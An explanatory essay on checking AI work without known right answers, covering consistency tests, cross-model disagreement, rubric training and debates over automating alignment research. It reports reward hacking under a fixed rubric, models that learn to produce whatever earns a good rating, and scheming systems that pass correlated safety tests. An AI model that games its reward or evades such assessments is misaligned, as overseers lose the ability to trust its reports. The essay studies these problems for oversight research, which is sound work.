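Even when nobody knows the right answers to several questions, people may know how those answers must be related. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning a World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues turn this into a general test. They look for a relation *P* between questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … that guarantees a relation *Q* between the true answers. If the questions satisfy *P* but the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

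One test of this used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Nobody can say exactly what a difficult position is worth, but even a novice can recognise an error when Leela's evaluations are inconsistent. For example, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling can't change the position's value. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and across 200,000 random positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68 per cent, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

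Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that bred positions to produce inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large failures as random testing. A low failure rate in random tests can therefore understate how many failures a targeted search would find.

Fluri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about the future. The table shows how often answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column tests Bayes' rule, which requires that P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*).

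| Model | An event and its opposite | Rewording a question | Quantities that can only rise or fall | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | not tested | 68.6% |

These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The last row is still informative because an instruction that nearly eliminated one kind of inconsistency did not reduce the others. Developers can only test and train on the rules they have thought of, and a model that follows those rules may still break others.

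Consistency checks can prove that a model has made an error, but passing them doesn't prove that its answers are right. A forecasting model that answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would satisfy the rules on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule, yet its answers would carry no information. The same applies to legal decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but reversed its decision when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A model that refused bail to everyone, whatever the facts of the case, would pass this check.

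### Checking one model against another

A model can be consistent because it holds the same wrong belief every time, in which case its own uncertainty doesn't reveal the error. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) therefore give a second model the question and the first model's answer, and measure how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. The score is 2 if the second model gives each word a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives each word a probability of one in 100. A high score suggests that the answer may be wrong.

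On a broad multiple-choice exam, the cross-model score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer just under 60 per cent of the time. Semantic entropy, a newer consistency check, measures how much one model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question ten times. It reached 61 per cent on a similar set of comparisons, though it did better than the cross-model score on arithmetic problems.

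On the exam questions, the second model didn't have to be stronger than the first. One of the best results, 90 per cent, came from two models of the same size but from different families, which presumably made different mistakes. The method fails when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the figure was 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Using Mistral's own uncertainty instead would have given 85 per cent.

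Without the right answers, which Gorbett and Jana had, an overseer could not tell the good pairs of models from the bad. This problem may grow as models improve. Suppose one model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a second model disagrees with it on 60 of those. Two better models might each get only 50 wrong but disagree on just 10 of them, because the easy mistakes are gone and the remaining ones come from the same misleading sources. The drop in disagreement would look like progress, but the check would catch only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60. The experiments used only small models, with at most eight billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the errors of leading models overlap.

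### Written rubrics and model judges

Another substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model applies to each piece of work. Training against a fixed rubric carries the usual risk of reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a small model trained this way to write fiction. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but when another model compared its stories from before and after training, it did not consistently rate the later ones higher.

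The paper's remedy is to keep changing what the model is rewarded for. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on one criterion. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion, which counts for half of the reward, while the older ones share the other half. The earlier method stopped improving the model within a few hundred steps, but this one was still improving it after 1,000. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time. The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, by 14.6 per cent.

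For fiction, readers' preferences are close to what the developers want, so the human test is good evidence that the stories improved. Readers' approval is a much poorer guide to whether a medical plan or a safety argument is right.

Someone also has to write the rubric, test suite or answer key, and developers increasingly give that job to a model. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at judging an answer they are shown than at listing all the acceptable ones. In one test, models received a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or wrote out every word that fitted. On a scale where 1 means no omissions and no wrong inclusions, the smallest model scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. When the models wrote tests for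 computer programs, only 19 to 42 per cent of correct programs passed, because the tests enforced requirements that were not in the task description.

The most common mistake was leaving out an acceptable answer, which is hard for a reviewer to notice. Suppose an answer key for "Name a prime factor of 8051" lists 83 and 91. A reviewer can divide by 91 and see that it is wrong. If the key lists only 83, every entry is correct, and the reviewer has to think of 97 unprompted. Models reviewing answer keys spotted planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A review that mostly removes entries will therefore tend to make a key too narrow.

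These results apply to models that wrote their lists without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason, the difference between judging and listing almost vanished on tasks with a simple rule. Reasoning helped less reliably with tests for programs, where a model has to work out the requirements from prose and examples. Discarding any test suite that rejected a known-correct program did help. The remaining suites rejected at most about 5 per cent of correct programs, but only 5 to 39 per cent of suites remained. Correcting the expected outputs by running a known-correct program kept several times as many suites. Both methods need at least one trusted answer for each task, which is itself a small gold standard.

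### Can people evaluate alignment research?

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has all of these problems. Researchers can quickly measure whether a training method makes today's models more honest. But they may learn only late, at great cost, or through a disaster whether the method will work on a much more capable system.

Leike's general argument for relying on evaluation draws on examples such as peer review. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* adds a reason specific to alignment. If alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to do, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. Leike also says that people can discard any AI-produced research they can't rigorously evaluate.

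The argument about convincing others shows that progress requires some ability to evaluate solutions, but not that people have enough of it, since a wrong solution can also be convincing. Discarding doubtful work helps only if the bad work looks doubtful. Leike acknowledges that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

#### Empirical and conceptual work

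The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that some kinds of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. He sorts them by the evidence available for judging them.

| Evidence available | Examples in alignment research | How well people have judged such work |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking | Easiest to judge |
| Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Studying the computations inside a model | Fairly well, as in physics or biology |
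| Only thought and argument | Threat models, overall strategies, safety cases | Poorly, with lasting disagreement, as in philosophy |

A piece of research can move between rows. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, people could mostly just argue about it, but researchers have since run experiments on it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical work will be enough to build an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Many copies of that system could then run experiments on oversight methods, which would also help people evaluate conceptual work.

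Carlsmith also notes that people often judge work by how it was produced. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still look at the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. This is harder with AI, because a human colleague is probably trying to do good research, while a model may have learned to produce whatever earns a good rating.

The plan is weakest at the step to conceptual work. Researchers can test an oversight method only where they know the right answers, and they know the fewest in conceptual work. Carlsmith accepts that even the case for trusting the first automated researcher would be partly conceptual, because somebody would have to combine many experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk. But companies also need to evaluate work without clear right answers in business strategy, product design and medicine, so they have strong commercial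 reasons to improve the methods.

#### Clients who can't recognise an expert

Wentworth is more pessimistic. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment research to AI would be in the same position. They couldn't tell an expert from a confident impostor, and repeated attempts wouldn't help because they wouldn't notice when the work had failed.

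One of Wentworth's examples is a user who asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. Colleagues inspect the model's internal workings, see no sign of deception and decide to trust the answer. They did check for deception, but the actual fault was that the model was only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer was no evidence about the plan.

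Readers replied that people regularly succeed in delegating work they couldn't do themselves. People who couldn't design an iPhone can still see that it makes calls, and President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to know whether astronauts had reached the Moon. Wentworth answered that delegation usually works because the product is fairly standard, or because experts in the field, such as doctors, notice when a colleague does a bad job. Alignment research has few standard products, and its experts often disagree.

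In a review published with the post, the reviewer objects that Wentworth doesn't fully engage with the idea that checking is easier than producing, and adds that an AI system could learn to explain its work in the way most useful to its audience. But the reviewer also asks how anyone would know that such training still works on alignment research, which the audience can't judge. The reviewer thinks that delegation could still help a very cautious developer somewhat, but that a reckless one might receive reckless plans.

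The Moon landing is a poor comparison for alignment because people could see that it had succeeded, whereas most failures in alignment research are not visible. Some failures are obvious, such as when a training method plainly doesn't work. Wentworth's argument also applies less to researchers who know the field than to the client in the sketch. Wentworth recommends that people who hope to delegate first learn more about alignment, and expects even partial knowledge to help.

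### Errors without sabotage

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents and use them to assess the generation after that. The danger is that an assessment could be convincing and reassuring but wrong.

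The argument is about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write an exact rule for it. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement is wrong in systematic ways, so collecting more of it doesn't help. One such task is deciding what a safety test implies. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to test it, so they have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge how well the results apply to the powerful system.

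Combining evidence also breaks down. Suppose that, before any testing, a system is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe system passes each of ten tests 90 per cent of the time, and a scheming one 30 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 59,000. Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption about how AI systems work, that this assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false a scheming system passes as often as a safe one. The chance that the system is scheming after ten passes is then about 9 per cent, and it would stay there however many more tests of the same kind the system passed. Someone who treated the results as independent would underestimate the risk several thousandfold, even if every individual result were correct.

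The paper gives several reasons why such errors could be harder to catch in AI research than in human research. Besides the familiar problems of training on human approval, shared blind spots and volume, agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

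Scientists have often been wrong for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They could safely wait for the correction, but a developer that wrongly deploys a dangerous system may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

The paper shows how an assessment could fail in this way, but not how likely that is. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports the paper's claim about training on approval. The claim that AI research will be more correlated than human research has less direct evidence, since human researchers also share training, fashions and assumptions. Debate and similar methods could help, but some of the smaller judgements they produce would still be fuzzy, and the paper finds that no existing method satisfactorily recombines parts whose uncertainties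 are correlated.

### Research judgement that results can score

Some research judgement does have a gold standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. Each model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Good choices led to a better final score, so nobody had to rate the models' ideas. A model that matched the best human expert with half as much compute for experiments counted as twice as good.

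Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a ratio of 2.3 to the best expert attempt on each problem. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model has a fairly clear lead over the experts, but of uncertain size. By this measure, the leading models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final performance, it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

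This is strong evidence against the view that nobody can verify research judgement. But the test covers only part of that judgement, because Sherburn set the research problems and the scoring in advance. An alignment researcher also has to decide which problems matter and whether a score measures anything important, and no final score can settle that. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

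Researchers have also tried to score the choice of questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications as its gold standard. Models read scientific papers available in 2025 and proposed new research, and the benchmark compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on specific approaches. Because the score measures how closely a proposal resembles what scientists published, a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

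Without a gold standard, Anthropic used expert opinion to build TASTE, a benchmark that tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments. At first, experienced researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement improved when they discussed their scores and Anthropic kept only the scores they felt confident about. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the final answers to the benchmark's 92 questions 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the answers, or about 55, compared with 46 expected from guessing. Because the remaining questions are those on which experts can agree, even a perfect score would reveal little about a model's judgement on disputed questions, and the benchmark does not show that the experts are right.

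### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

If skills learned on checkable tasks reliably carried over to uncheckable ones, developers could train models on mathematics and code and get good judgement about strategy as well. Models already write well, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that writing, although fuzzy, is easy to supervise, so developers could train it directly on human feedback. Progress in writing therefore doesn't show that training on mathematics would improve judgement on tasks where the feedback is wrong.

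A more targeted approach is to train on a checkable task that closely resembles the uncheckable one. Suppose developers want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they already know those results. The system might learn a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests measure only whether a model sounds honest, the system could become excellent at predicting their results and still design experiments with the same flaw.

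In the post *TASTE*, a researcher involved in the benchmark doubts that gains on one hard-to-verify task transfer very well, because models would probably already be much stronger if they did. The researcher suggests that with many such benchmarks, developers could select training methods that also improve results on held-out benchmarks. Leike's report of little progress on hard fuzzy tasks during 2025 is also evidence against easy transfer, though models have improved a good deal since.

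Researchers can test transfer by using tasks with known answers and withholding the answers. The UK institute proposes experiments like Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching study, in which non-experts supervise an AI system on tasks that experts can judge. It also proposes using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, and exercises in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. These experiments would measure the error rates of both the supervisors and the AI. They can only use tasks where somebody knows the answer, so researchers would still have to judge whether the results apply to other tasks.
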